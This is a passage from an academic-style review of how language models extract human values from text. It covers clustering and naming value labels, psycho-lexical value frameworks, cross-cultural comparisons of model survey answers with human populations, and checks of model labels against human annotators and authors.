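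At this step, the embedding model partly sets the default standard, and it may come from a different developer than the model that named the values. Both studies used all-mpnet-base-v2. Embeddings reflect how people use words, and people tend to write about filial duty and caring for parents in the same contexts, so the two labels are likely to end up close together even though they can lead a person to opposite decisions. Repeating the clustering with another embedding model, a different number of groups and new random starting points would show which labels stay together every time.

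In Huang and colleagues' version, a Claude model also helps build the hierarchy. K-means groups similar labels into neighbourhoods, and Claude then proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates and assigns every label to a category. Claude receives the labels in random order so that their position does not bias the result. The lower levels of the hierarchy keep distinctions that the top level loses, such as those between "patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy".

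### Naming the clusters

A cluster's name has to cover all its members, so it is usually more general than any of them. Chen and colleagues trace one value through their hierarchy, and the care-home writer's motive could follow a similar path:

| Level | Actual example from Chen and colleagues | Made-up example for the care-home text |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted value | Perseverance in Love | Filial duty |
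| First clustering | Loyalty in Relationship | Caring for parents |
| Second clustering | Commitment | Family care |
| Top level | Benevolence & Connection | Care |

The label "filial duty" disappears after the first clustering. Its cluster also contained "looking after elderly parents" and "parents' wellbeing", and the model chose a name that suited most of them. By the top level, the writer's wish to keep his mother out of a care home is under the same heading as other people's wish for kinder nurses in care homes.

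A model trained mainly on text that treats looking after parents as an act of affection might name the cluster "care", while another might name it "family duty". Researchers can expose such differences by showing the items in the cluster to several models and to people from different communities, and asking each to name it without seeing the others' answers.

The usual checks may miss the problem, because a heading can be correct for every value under it and still hide the distinction that matters to a particular reader. Two authors sorted Chen and colleagues' values into the four top-level groups, and where they agreed with each other, the clustering matched them 97% of the time. "Filial duty" would pass this test because it does belong under "Benevolence & Connection".

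### Reviewing by hand

In both studies, the researchers read through all the clusters and rewrote names that were unclear, wordy or inaccurate. This review adds the researchers' own notions of value to the model's. A reviewer who sees the heading "care" above a list of labels that sound like care has little reason to object, especially if an earlier merge has already removed "filial duty". It would be better to give reviewers the original labels first and ask which ones they would refuse to combine. Some reviewers should come from the communities that wrote the texts.

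Huang and colleagues also had six people review the values Claude extracted from 80 conversations. The reviewers thought of values they would have named, then judged whether Claude's output covered them. They approved 98.8% of the outputs for the chatbot's values and 93.8% for the users' values. This check is somewhat stricter than simply approving labels, but the reviewers still saw Claude's answers, and the researchers did not measure how much the reviewers agreed with one another.

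The possible bias from using Claude models to judge conversations with Claude is harder to remove by review. Huang and colleagues found that the chatbot's most common value was "helpfulness", in 23.4% of the conversations, and the bias may have raised that figure. However, they argue that Claude may also be better at recognising the principles behind Claude's replies. Both could be true, and having another company's model label the same texts would help to separate the two effects. Public collections of chatbot conversations make this possible without exposing private data.

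The list has other stated limits that affect its reuse. It draws on conversations with one company's product over a short period, and it excludes rare interactions. Its labels are short English phrases even when the conversation was in another language, so it may under-represent other cultures' values.

### From value words to a framework

Some researchers use the extracted words to build a new framework. They rely on the psycho-lexical hypothesis, which holds that people develop words for the differences that matter to them, so a community's language should have words for its important values. Psychologists traditionally collected value words from dictionaries, removed synonyms and obscure terms, and had people rate themselves or others on the remaining words. They then looked for groups of words whose ratings rose and fell together.

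The hypothesis gives researchers a reason to work in the writers' own language. Chinese has a common one-syllable word, *xiào*, where English has the bookish phrase "filial piety". A model that must use a short, familiar English label may well produce "respect" or "care" instead.

*Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models themselves. Its method, ValueLex, had more than 30 models list their own values under various settings, which made 525 "respondents". The answers contained 43,884 words, which the researchers reduced to 197 distinct terms and then to three dimensions: competence, character and integrity. To avoid subjective bias, they had GPT-4 name the clusters, but this only replaced their own notion of values with GPT-4's.

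ValueLex also suggests that training can narrow the words a model uses. Models that had only learned to predict text produced 564 distinct terms from just 183 respondents. One such model listed "Family", "Money" and "Faith", whereas a model trained to follow instructions listed "Confidentiality", "Competence" and "Objectivity". Describing oneself is a different task from labelling someone else's letter, but a model that rarely produces "family" unprompted may be a poor choice for letters about family duty.

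Ye and colleagues regard self-description as prone to bias, and their Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach infers values from what models write. It has five steps:

1. A model extracts short value-laden statements, which the researchers call perceptions, from text that language models have written.
2. Kaleido, a model trained on the ValuePrism collection of values, rights and duties, names the values behind each statement.
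3. Software removes duplicates and keeps the more frequent of any two overlapping values.
4. Another model measures how strongly each of 693 test subjects supports each remaining value, based on their answers to requests for advice. The subjects are 33 language models, each with 21 different instructions.
5. A statistical method, principal component analysis, finds groups of values that rise and fall together across the subjects.

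The result was a framework of five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Ye and colleagues compared it with Schwartz's ten values and with the four broad regions of his circle. Two of their measures, CFI and RMSEA, indicate how well a framework's groupings reproduce the correlations in the data:

| Test | Five new factors | Schwartz's four regions | Schwartz's ten values |
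|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy at predicting which of two models is safer | 87% ± 9 | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 |

The new framework does better on CFI and slightly worse on RMSEA. Statisticians usually want a CFI of at least 0.90, so none of the three frameworks fits well. Schwartz's was also at a disadvantage, because the test used the new method's own value labels and an embedding model sorted them into his categories. The new framework's accuracy is higher, but the ranges overlap. In a further test, Ye and colleagues trained models towards each framework's targets. Training towards the new framework's targets gave slightly better harmlessness scores and almost identical helpfulness scores.

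The method also included a declared list of values. Twenty of the 21 instructions told the model to act as an assistant with a particular desire, and 19 of those desires correspond to Schwartz's nineteen values. The five factors therefore partly describe how models behave when they play those roles.

Ye and colleagues report that their 123 values cover real conversations thoroughly, with an average of 47.6 values relevant to each one. That high average could equally mean that the detector attributes values too freely. For example, 47 values would be implausibly many for the two sentences of the care-home text.

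The approach has so far used only English text written by models, but its last step, principal component analysis, could help with human letters. This step groups values that the same subjects tend to support, whereas embeddings group values whose names have similar meanings. If the ministry found that letters expressing filial duty seldom expressed other kinds of care, it would have good reason to keep "filial duty" as a separate heading, even if the names of these values are similar in meaning.

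### What to record

Another person can repeat an extraction, or find out where it went wrong, only if the researchers keep a record of their choices:

- **Model version.** This means the exact version of every model that filtered, extracted, embedded or named the values. Huang and colleagues give dated versions of the two Claude models they used for extraction. Companies withdraw old models, so researchers should also save the raw output where privacy allows.
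- **Prompt.** Researchers should publish the full wording, including examples and rules for naming. Without it, nobody could have known that VAL-Bench's labels contain moral judgements.
- **Language.** The record should give the language of the texts, the prompt and the labels, and say whether anyone translated the texts first.
- **Sampling settings.** The most important is temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between runs. Chen and colleagues report a temperature of 0 for the models' choices between options but give none for the extraction of values. The number of runs matters too.
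- **Merge rules.** These include how similar two labels must be before they merge, which one survives, how many clusters the researchers asked for and which names they changed by hand.
- **Discarded labels.** The ministry's file would have a line that reads "filial duty → family care, 12 letters", so that someone who disagrees with the merger can undo it.

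## Whose values the default answer resembles

A full record of an extraction shows where the model's default standard affected the result, but not whose notion of human values that standard resembles. A ministry would want to know this before giving a model letters from people who disagree about elderly care as sharply as Georgians and the Dutch do. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from researchers asking a model questions about values and comparing its answers with people's.

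### Comparing a model with a population

International surveys suit this purpose because people in many countries have answered the same questions. Speech and everyday decisions also reveal values, but *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) points out that no data of this kind cover as many countries while also including shared questions and details about each respondent.

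Researchers first turn the survey questions into prompts. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses about six to ten prompts for each question from the World Values Survey, so the result depends less on one wording. It also warns that some questions barely distinguish between countries, or measure people's circumstances more than their values. Researchers then run each prompt many times, or read the probability that the model gives to each answer, and compare the resulting distribution with the distribution of answers in each population. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses a typical design, in which four models answered 101 questions for 13 combinations of language and country, producing 21,008 answers.

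Total variation distance is a simple way to compare two distributions. It is half the sum of the differences between the shares giving each answer, ignoring plus and minus signs. Identical distributions score 0, and distributions with no overlap score 1. Here is a made-up example for the question of whether grown-up children have a duty to care for their parents:

| | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Distance from the model |
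|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (100 runs) | 20% | 60% | 20% | |
| Country A | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.50 |
| Country B | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.20 |

For country A, the distance is (|0.20 − 0.45| + |0.60 − 0.10| + |0.20 − 0.45|) ÷ 2 = 0.50, so the model is closer to country B. But if the researchers compared only averages, scoring agreement as 1, "neither" as 0 and disagreement as −1, the model and country A would both score 0, even though the model mostly answers "neither" and the country is split evenly between agreement and disagreement. A claim that a model has "Swedish values", for example, therefore depends partly on the measure.

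Whose values the answer resembles also depends on whether the prompt asks for the model's own view, a typical person's view or the view of someone from a named country. Answers given for a typical person are probably the best guide to the default standard, because a model that names "the human values" in a letter has to apply some idea of people in general.

### Early comparisons

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. The match was poor overall and especially poor for some groups, including people over 65 and the widowed. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) extended the comparison to other countries and found that the models' default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some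 European and South American countries.

In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues plotted ChatGPT on a map of countries' values as if it were a country. IT Brief New Zealand reports that it fell squarely within the Western group, away from the clusters of Asian, Latin American and Muslim-majority societies.

Fischer and colleagues (2023) came closer to extracting values by examining the text ChatGPT wrote in response to prompts about Schwartz values. They found little explicit bias towards particular values, although the text tended not to distinguish clearly between socially oriented values. A model that blurs these distinctions could easily turn "filial duty" into "care".

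These studies mostly treated a model as a single respondent with settled views. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, tested whether that is reasonable. They gave six models, including GPT-4, a 57-item questionnaire on the nineteen Schwartz values, 300 times for each type of prompt, and compared the results with answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. With an ordinary prompt, the correlations among a model's value ratings did not follow Schwartz's circle as people's do. They came much closer to the human pattern when the prompt told the model to answer as someone who prized a particular value, such as obeying all laws. A model's average answers to an ordinary prompt may therefore not describe any plausible person.

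### Comparisons from 2026

The largest recent comparison, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), put 242 World Values Survey questions to 106 models and compared their answers with those of about 95,000 people. Each question appeared with 625 different backgrounds, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy. That makes 151,250 queries per model, close to the paper's figure of 150,000, and about 16 million in total. Elsewhere, the paper gives a total of 31.8 million, which would fit if every model had answered each query twice.

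The researchers converted all the answers into scores on the ten Schwartz values and measured how far each model was from each country. Their measure, the 2-Wasserstein distance, takes account of both the average and the spread. For a single value with bell-shaped distributions, it works out as:

distance² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even their closest match among the countries. Differences in averages accounted for about 92% of the squared distance. The models' answers were also unusually uniform, and for 11 of 21 representative models, they varied less than the answers of people in any country.

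Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that training concentrates models on an idealised set of values at the edge of the human range. Of the 12 large commercial models they describe in detail, nine were closest to a type of respondent who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, a type that only about 10% of people match. But the models differed a lot from one another, so it is risky to talk about a single default standard for language models. Claude Opus 4.6's distance from the global human average was 0.608 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 1.505, compared with a human baseline of 0.527.

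The conversion into Schwartz values is a weak point. Five language models decided by majority vote which values each survey question measures. All five assigned the question "how important are friends in your life?" to stimulation and conformity, and the researchers treat this unanimity as a sign of high confidence. Most readers of Schwartz would surely have chosen benevolence, which covers devotion to people close to us. If other questions have similar labels, the models' own notion of values has shaped the scale meant to measure it. The backgrounds are also a problem, since the survey's respondents did not have to imagine themselves under various kinds of pressure.

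Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, placed Gemma 4 31B on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which plots societies on two axes, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. When asked to answer as a typical human, the model fell in the Catholic Europe zone. When asked to answer as the average person from a named country, it moved towards that country's position but did not reach it. Its answers also varied far less than people's.

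The two results are compatible because a model can fall inside a cultural zone on two axes and still be far from every country when measured on ten axes. "Western" may be the best short description of where such a model lies relative to different societies, even if few Westerners would give its answers.

The match also varies within Europe. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with the European Social Survey and found the closest match with Scandinavian and central European countries and the weakest with some Balkan and Baltic ones. The gap between Sweden, the closest match, and Bulgaria, the weakest, was larger than the gap between groups within any one social or demographic factor. But Claude Opus 4.7 and a large Mistral model tended to choose the midpoint of the scale, which makes a model look close to any population with moderate answers.

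Models can have more information about other people's values than their default answers show. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 could predict how the opinions of particular groups differ from the national figure. For the 382 differences too large to be sampling noise, the models got the direction right about 79% to 83% of the time, with half credit where they predicted no difference.

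Describing people's values may work better than naming their country. Abels and colleagues turned respondents' survey answers into short written descriptions and had models answer in those roles. This reduced errors for most models and countries, especially for populations that training data tend to under-represent, such as Ghana's. A ministry might likewise get better answers by telling a model how a community thinks about parents than by telling it where the letter-writers were born.

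### A narrower range of values

Survey answers show which options a model picks, but not the values it would cite as reasons. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared both verdicts and reasons in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, using posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters give a verdict and usually explain it.

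The researchers started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral story so that models would not recognise the forum and repeat what they had learned from it. They kept only the 7.2% of stories that GPT-4o-mini never identified as coming from the forum in three attempts. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, giving a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and a short rationale.

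For each dilemma, the researchers calculated the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable. The average gap was about 25 percentage points for GPT models and 28 for Claude models. A panel that mixed answers from several models had the smallest gap, at 22 points. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender did not narrow the gap.

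The gaps were small where nearly all commenters agreed and grew as people disagreed more. For dilemmas that split people about evenly, the gaps reached about 30 points for the panel and 34 for GPT models. One would expect this from a model that gives nearly the same verdict every time. If it answers "acceptable" in all 32 runs and people are evenly split, the gap is 50 points. Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often settled on one verdict in such cases, usually "acceptable".

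To compare the reasons, the researchers ran Kaleido, the value-naming model that Ye and colleagues also used, on both the human and the model rationales. It produced 3,783 distinct value expressions. Software grouped these into 73 clusters, GPT-4o-mini named the clusters, and five people revised them into a final list of 60 values. The two sides had nine of their ten most common values in common, but used them at very different rates:

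| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Each side's ten most common values together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Models cited autonomy four times as often as people did. People cited communication, inclusivity and child welfare, among other values, more often than models did. The brother in the care-home text has roughly these values in mind when he mentions the writer's children.

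The human answers come from Reddit commenters, who are comfortable judging strangers online and don't represent humanity as a whole. Some of the difference could also come from writing style, which may affect the values Kaleido detects. A model may mention "autonomy" outright, while a commenter only implies it by writing "it's your house, do what you want". The clusters also overlapped heavily, with a separation score of 0.09 on a scale that goes up to 1, and "care", "compassion" and "well-being" could arguably be grouped together. Still, style alone probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between 82% and 35%.

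Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap by telling the model to reason from a few values, drawn at random for each answer in proportion to how often people had cited them for that topic. The average gap in verdicts fell from 22 points to 8, and the top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. These results may overstate how well the method would work on new people, because the proportions came from the same comments that the models' answers were compared with. Profiles based on Moral Foundations Theory, which has far fewer categories, did not help at all.

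Models also differ from people on everyday tasks that don't ask about morality. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave 30 such tasks to six models and to 100 online workers in the United States. One task was to choose between a chain store's fruit basket and a farmers' market basket that cost 11% more. Three-quarters of the people chose the farmers' market basket, but most models rarely did. On 21 of the 30 tasks, all six models differed significantly from the people. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Still, the comparison group was American, so the result is a reason to be cautious about calling a model's default simply "American".

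### Where the default comes from

At least four things could explain whose values the default answer resembles: the text the model learned from, the people who rated its answers, the principles its developer wrote down, and the language of the prompt. Their effects are hard to separate because all four apply to most models.

The best evidence on the effect of training text comes from a model that had little other training. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests run in 2021 on an early version of GPT-3, before OpenAI had done much to adjust its behaviour. About 93% of the model's training text was in English, with roughly 900 times as many English words as Chinese ones. The team, which had ties to ten countries, chose laws, speeches and philosophical works whose values differ from those most Americans report, and had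 GPT-3 summarise each one several times.

One text was the statement of principles in Australia's firearms law, which makes gun ownership a privilege that depends on public safety. Four of the six summaries kept this value reasonably well. One of the other two warned that the government would eventually take away everyone's guns and their right to defend themselves, and urged Australians to ask their representatives to vote against the law. Only three of nine summaries kept the meaning of a passage by Simone de Beauvoir that mocks men's wish for a woman who resists and then submits. One of the others turned it into dating advice about why women find nice men boring.

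The team ran 20 trials in which the model was given a speech by Angela Merkel, who had defended admitting refugees as a constitutional duty. According to the paper, six outputs were faithful, ten changed the values and five made little sense, although these counts add up to 21. In one output, the speaker favours limiting immigration. The model preserved the values in UN and UNESCO documents better, perhaps because their authors had already negotiated wording that many countries could accept.

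Johnson and colleagues say that they chose their examples to illustrate, not to represent all outputs. An untuned model like this one continues a text in a likely way. The summary of the firearms law reads like an American forum post about gun control, which may be what the model was imitating. The tests therefore can't show how a late-2026 model would summarise the same law, though it would very probably do much better. They do show that a Western, and specifically American, slant can appear before raters or written principles have had much influence.

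In the next stage of training, InstructGPT, the model that led to ChatGPT, learned from answers that people had written and from ratings of its own answers. The blog post *right now chatgpt is multilingual but monocultural but its learning your values* notes that InstructGPT's developers described it as aligned with the values of the 40 contractors they first hired. Johnson and colleagues report that 74% of the raters were US citizens in another OpenAI project, which tried to teach GPT-3 better values from a small set of texts.

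Those figures show who could have influenced the models, but not how much they did. Comparing models before and after this stage gives a better idea. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that the stage made answers more concentrated and moved their average, in a direction that varied by developer. Qwen models moved almost straight towards the human average, while early Llama models moved in a quite different direction. This fits an earlier finding by Biedma and colleagues that models trained to follow instructions use a narrower vocabulary for their own values. But this stage combines raters' preferences with example answers and the developer's rules, so its effects can't be attributed to raters alone.

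Developers also write down how their models should behave, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested models where such guidance gives no clear answer. They paired values from the 3,307 that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations, and generated over 300,000 requests in which a model could hardly serve both values in a pair. One request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than rich urban ones. Claude Opus 4 strongly favoured fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

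Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and other models scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). At least two models behaved in meaningfully different ways in more than 220,000 scenarios, and in more than 70,000 some models favoured a value that others opposed. Some priorities differed by developer. Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models on efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok on emotional depth. Other values, such as social equity, showed no clear pattern by company.

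The study then checked five OpenAI models' responses against OpenAI's published guidance. Where the twelve models disagreed strongly, all five broke the guidance in the same scenario 5 to 13 times as often as they did in other scenarios. The researchers traced many of these cases to principles that contradict each other or are open to interpretation. For instance, assuming good intentions can conflict with refusing risky requests. When the principles don't settle a question, other parts of a model's training determine its answer, which can look arbitrary.

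This is good evidence that written guidance leaves many value conflicts unresolved, but weaker evidence that the guidance explains the differences between companies. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues acknowledge that training text and other factors could also contribute to those differences. Their scenarios came from values that Claude tends to express, and Claude models did most of the scoring.

Finally, the same model can answer differently depending on the language of the prompt. In a study that MIT Sloan describes, Lu, Song and Zhang asked an American model, GPT, and a Chinese one, ERNIE, the same questions in English and Chinese. They attribute the models' cultural tendencies to their training data. A prompt in Chinese could make a model rely more on what it learned from Chinese text. If so, the prompt's language would be one way the training data influences the answer, rather than a separate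 cause.

However, prompting a model in a given language does not reliably bring out the values of that language's speakers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) examined where models place the neutral point on 14 political topics in 16 languages. The language affected the placement, but no language leaned in a fixed direction. The pair of languages furthest apart on one topic could be close together, or reversed, on another. The researchers also grouped languages by the models' answers and compared these groups with Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilizations. Across 330 defensible ways of making this comparison, the median result was 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Translating the ministry's prompt into Georgian therefore does not guarantee that the answer will reflect Georgian values.

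Of the four causes, training text is the best-supported explanation for the Western tilt, because a model with almost no later training already showed it. Later training seems to better explain why today's models give such uniform answers and why models from different companies differ.

### Answers that change with the question

All of this assumes that a model's answers reflect something fairly stable. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) challenges that assumption. Questionnaires usually force a model to pick one of the listed options, and models gave substantially different answers when the researchers removed that requirement. The answers also changed with how the choice was forced and with small changes in wording. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan et al., 2025) makes a similar case against tests of cultural alignment. It reports that results depended on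 question format, that a model's match with a culture on some topics did not predict its match on others, and that instructions to adopt a culture had erratic effects.

If they are right, a headline such as "ChatGPT thinks like a Dutchman" may hold only for one questionnaire in one format. Some results from Zhang, Chen and colleagues support the objection. In two small models, changing only the prompt shifted most of the ten Schwartz values about as much as countries typically differ. Across the models they studied, power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most easily, while universalism and benevolence hardly moved.

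However, those prompts put the model in demanding situations, which is a bigger change than rephrasing a question. People's answers also depend on circumstances and wording, although survey researchers have had decades to learn how to control for this. Some patterns also appear across quite different methods. The Western tilt appears in both survey answers and summaries of other people's texts, and the lack of variety appears in both survey answers and free-text reasons. Purely random answers would be unlikely to produce the same tilt repeatedly.

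The objection therefore counts mostly against precise claims. Researchers can test a claim about resemblance by rephrasing the questions, changing the order of the options, and letting the model answer freely or decline. If rephrasing changes a model's answers by more than the difference between Swedes' and Bulgarians' answers, there is no basis for saying which of the two groups it resembles. If its answers stay on the same side of the map in every test, it is reasonable to make the broader claim that they resemble those of the countries on that side.

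### From a model's answers to its labels

Even a stable result might not be of much use to the ministry, because a model's own answers don't necessarily determine how it interprets other people. An atheist historian can recognise piety in a medieval letter, and a model that would choose the care home for its imaginary mother may still correctly label the writer's motive "filial duty". Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 predicted group opinions successfully, which suggests that models have much of the information needed to do this.

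A model that has that knowledge may not use it when a prompt just asks for "the human values" in a text. GPT-3's summaries did replace an author's values with the model's own slant, though that case is old and extreme. Current models also interpret the same text differently from one another. When Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro decide whether answers complied with OpenAI's guidance, the models agreed only moderately (0.42 on a version of kappa for more than two judges). That result doesn't show whether the models' own values caused the disagreement.

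A direct test would have the same models label letters and answer survey questions. Researchers could collect letters about elderly care and have Georgian and Dutch readers label them without seeing any model's answer. They would keep only the letters that the two groups label differently, because the others can't show whose reading a model shares. Several models would then label these letters without being given a list of values, and answer survey questions about family duty. If the models whose survey answers were closest to those of Dutch respondents also labeled the letters most like the Dutch readers, that would show a link between a model's survey answers and its labels.

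Such a correlation could still have another source, such as the amount of Dutch text each model learned from. To rule this out, researchers could train one model towards Georgian survey answers, without showing it any labelled letters, and see whether its labels change too. If only the answers changed, survey comparisons would be a poor guide to value extraction. If both changed, they could repeat the test with a definition of filial duty in the prompt to measure how much of the shift a declared framework prevents.

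## Checking extracted values against people

The proposed experiment with Georgian and Dutch readers depends on people labelling letters without seeing any model's answer. Most published checks are acceptance checks, which ask less of people and tend to produce high scores. A few researchers have gone to the authors of the texts instead, and compared a model's output with what these people report about their own values. A model can do well on one check and badly on another, because each compares it with something different:

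| Check | What people do with the care-home text | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance check | Readers see the label "care" and say whether it is acceptable | The label is defensible | Whether readers would have chosen it, and what the model missed |
| Blind labelling | Readers name the value before they see any model's label | The model interprets the text as these readers do | Whether the readers understood the writer |
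| Self-report | The writer says what he values | The model's picture of him matches his own | Whether he knows his motives, and whether the text reveals them |

### Accepting the model's labels

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 everyday situations, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries and was used to train Kaleido, a model that names the values relevant to a situation. Three crowdworkers reviewed each entry in a tenth of the dataset, with GPT-4's explanation shown alongside it. All three approved the entry in 91% of cases. They could also add anything GPT-4 had missed, and did so 0.35% of the time.

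The 91% is good evidence that GPT-4's entries were reasonable, since a single objection was enough to count against an entry. The 0.35% is much weaker evidence that the lists were complete, because thinking of a missing value takes effort and a plausible list makes it harder. Someone who would have written "filial duty" on a blank page may see "family well-being", decide it is close enough and report nothing missing.

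Sorensen and colleagues also recruited 613 people from a range of racial, sexual and other groups to find out whose values the collection represents. The participants judged 683 entries for 100 situations and could point out missing perspectives. The researchers found no statistically significant differences between groups.

This does not show that the list represents everyone. The researchers acknowledge that all the participants lived in the United States, so the result is not evidence about Georgians or the Dutch. The study may also have been too small to detect some differences. Participants made 31,000 judgements, about 50 each, so the 34 Hispanic participants together made only two or three per entry on average.

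Even a perfect result would show only that people approve the listed values, not that they rank them the same way. Both brothers in the care-home text could accept "filial duty" and "safety" as relevant and still disagree about where their mother should live. A group may also approve the nearest substitute when its own word for a value is missing from the list.

Other results from the same study suggest that approval depends partly on something other than accuracy. Reviewers compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations. Kaleido's win rate for accuracy was 69% when it gave about 11 entries per situation, but 32% when the researchers set it to give about five. A list trimmed to the most relevant entries should contain fewer mistakes, so reviewers were probably rewarding length.

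Sorensen and colleagues then asked 18 people about each of 700 entries and compared the share who found an entry relevant with Kaleido's relevance score. The correlations were only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size. Kaleido had learned relevance from what GPT-4 listed, so GPT-4's lists seem to be a poor guide to how many people would find a value relevant.

Reviewers can accept most of a model's labels even when the model has missed many values. Suppose a model gives 300 labels to a set of letters and reviewers accept 276. Precision is 276 ÷ 300, or 0.92, the same as the share of GPT-4o's labels that Chen and colleagues accepted. Other readers then label the letters without seeing the model's labels and find 500 values, including all 276. Recall is 276 ÷ 500, or 0.55, and the F1 score is 0.69. The reviewers could not have noticed the 224 missing values because their screen showed only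 the model's labels.

The example also favors the model, because it assumes blind readers would have chosen every label the reviewers accepted. If the readers had chosen only 200 of those labels, precision would be 0.67, recall 0.40 and F1 0.50.

### Labelling blind

In Chetvergov and colleagues' experiment with short Russian texts, twelve people also labelled the texts blind. Two annotators worked independently on each text and chose the same value 62.4% of the time (kappa 0.58). The 20 models' first choices matched the reference labels 68.3% of the time, and their top three choices included the reference label 89.2% of the time.

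Chetvergov and colleagues found that people matched the reference 78.1% of the time, which is better than the average model but worse than the best one. The 62.4% and 68.3% figures don't show that models did better than people, because the first compares one person with another and the second compares a model with the reference.

The reference labels came from two other models. The researchers kept only the texts on which those models agreed, about a third of those both had labelled, and then took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. Few texts as ambiguous as the care-home one would have remained. The reference labels were usually sensible, since the two annotators agreed on a different value for only 13 texts. But a model that scores 68% on these texts would probably do worse on a ministry's letters.

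The most useful result is the direction of the errors:

| Value in the text | Value the models chose instead | How often | How often the reverse happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The model confuses stimulation and hedonism in both directions, so those errors partly cancel out in a total, but the other errors don't. Suppose 100 letters demand decent care for every old person (universalism) and another 100 express devotion to the writer's own parents (benevolence). With the error rates for this pair alone, the model would report about 73 and 127. A ministry would conclude that the public cares more about family than about equal access, although the letters were evenly divided.

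Errors like these also shift the overall distribution of values. Texts about conservation values made up 29.9% of the set, but the models assigned only 26.9% to that category. Self-transcendence fell from 20.0% to 18.2%, and nearly all of the difference went to openness to change. A population would therefore look somewhat less attached to custom and order in the models' results than it does in its own writing.

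A researcher who knows the direction of a model's error can correct the totals for it, but only for that model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma 4 26B, the most accurate model, made most of these errors fairly rarely.

Detecting a value is easier than judging how much it matters to someone, as van der Veek found in *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization* (2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology. The study used 20 conversations in which a chatbot encouraged someone to reflect on their values in a decision about public safety. Two people independently noted which values each participant expressed, ranked them and rated their importance, then settled their differences. Three language models small enough to run on a personal computer did the same task. This table gives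 kappa for each comparison. For rank and importance, kappa is weighted to penalise large differences more than small ones and excludes values that both sides had marked as absent.

| Task | The two people, before discussion | Each model and the people's agreed answer | Pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which values are present | 0.92 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Rank of each value | 0.82 | 0.54–0.57 | 0.62–0.70 |
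| Importance of each value | 0.86 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.59–0.70 |

The models were nearly as good as people at finding values but much worse at ranking them. They also agreed with one another more than with the people. A ministry that ran three models and took the majority answer could therefore get a ranking that looks reliable but that its own staff would reject.

Values were relatively easy to find in this study because participants often named them outright and the prompt defined four of the eight that came up. The care-home writer, by contrast, never names his. Both coders were computer scientists, so values specialists might have classified the values differently.

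### Asking the authors

Even when blind readers all agree about a writer, they can be wrong. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) compared a model's account of people's values with their own. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that behaved like a friend and whose instructions did not mention values. They sent it 159 messages each on average, on topics such as work, family, food and games. They also completed the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire, and a model then answered the same questions on their behalf from the chats alone.

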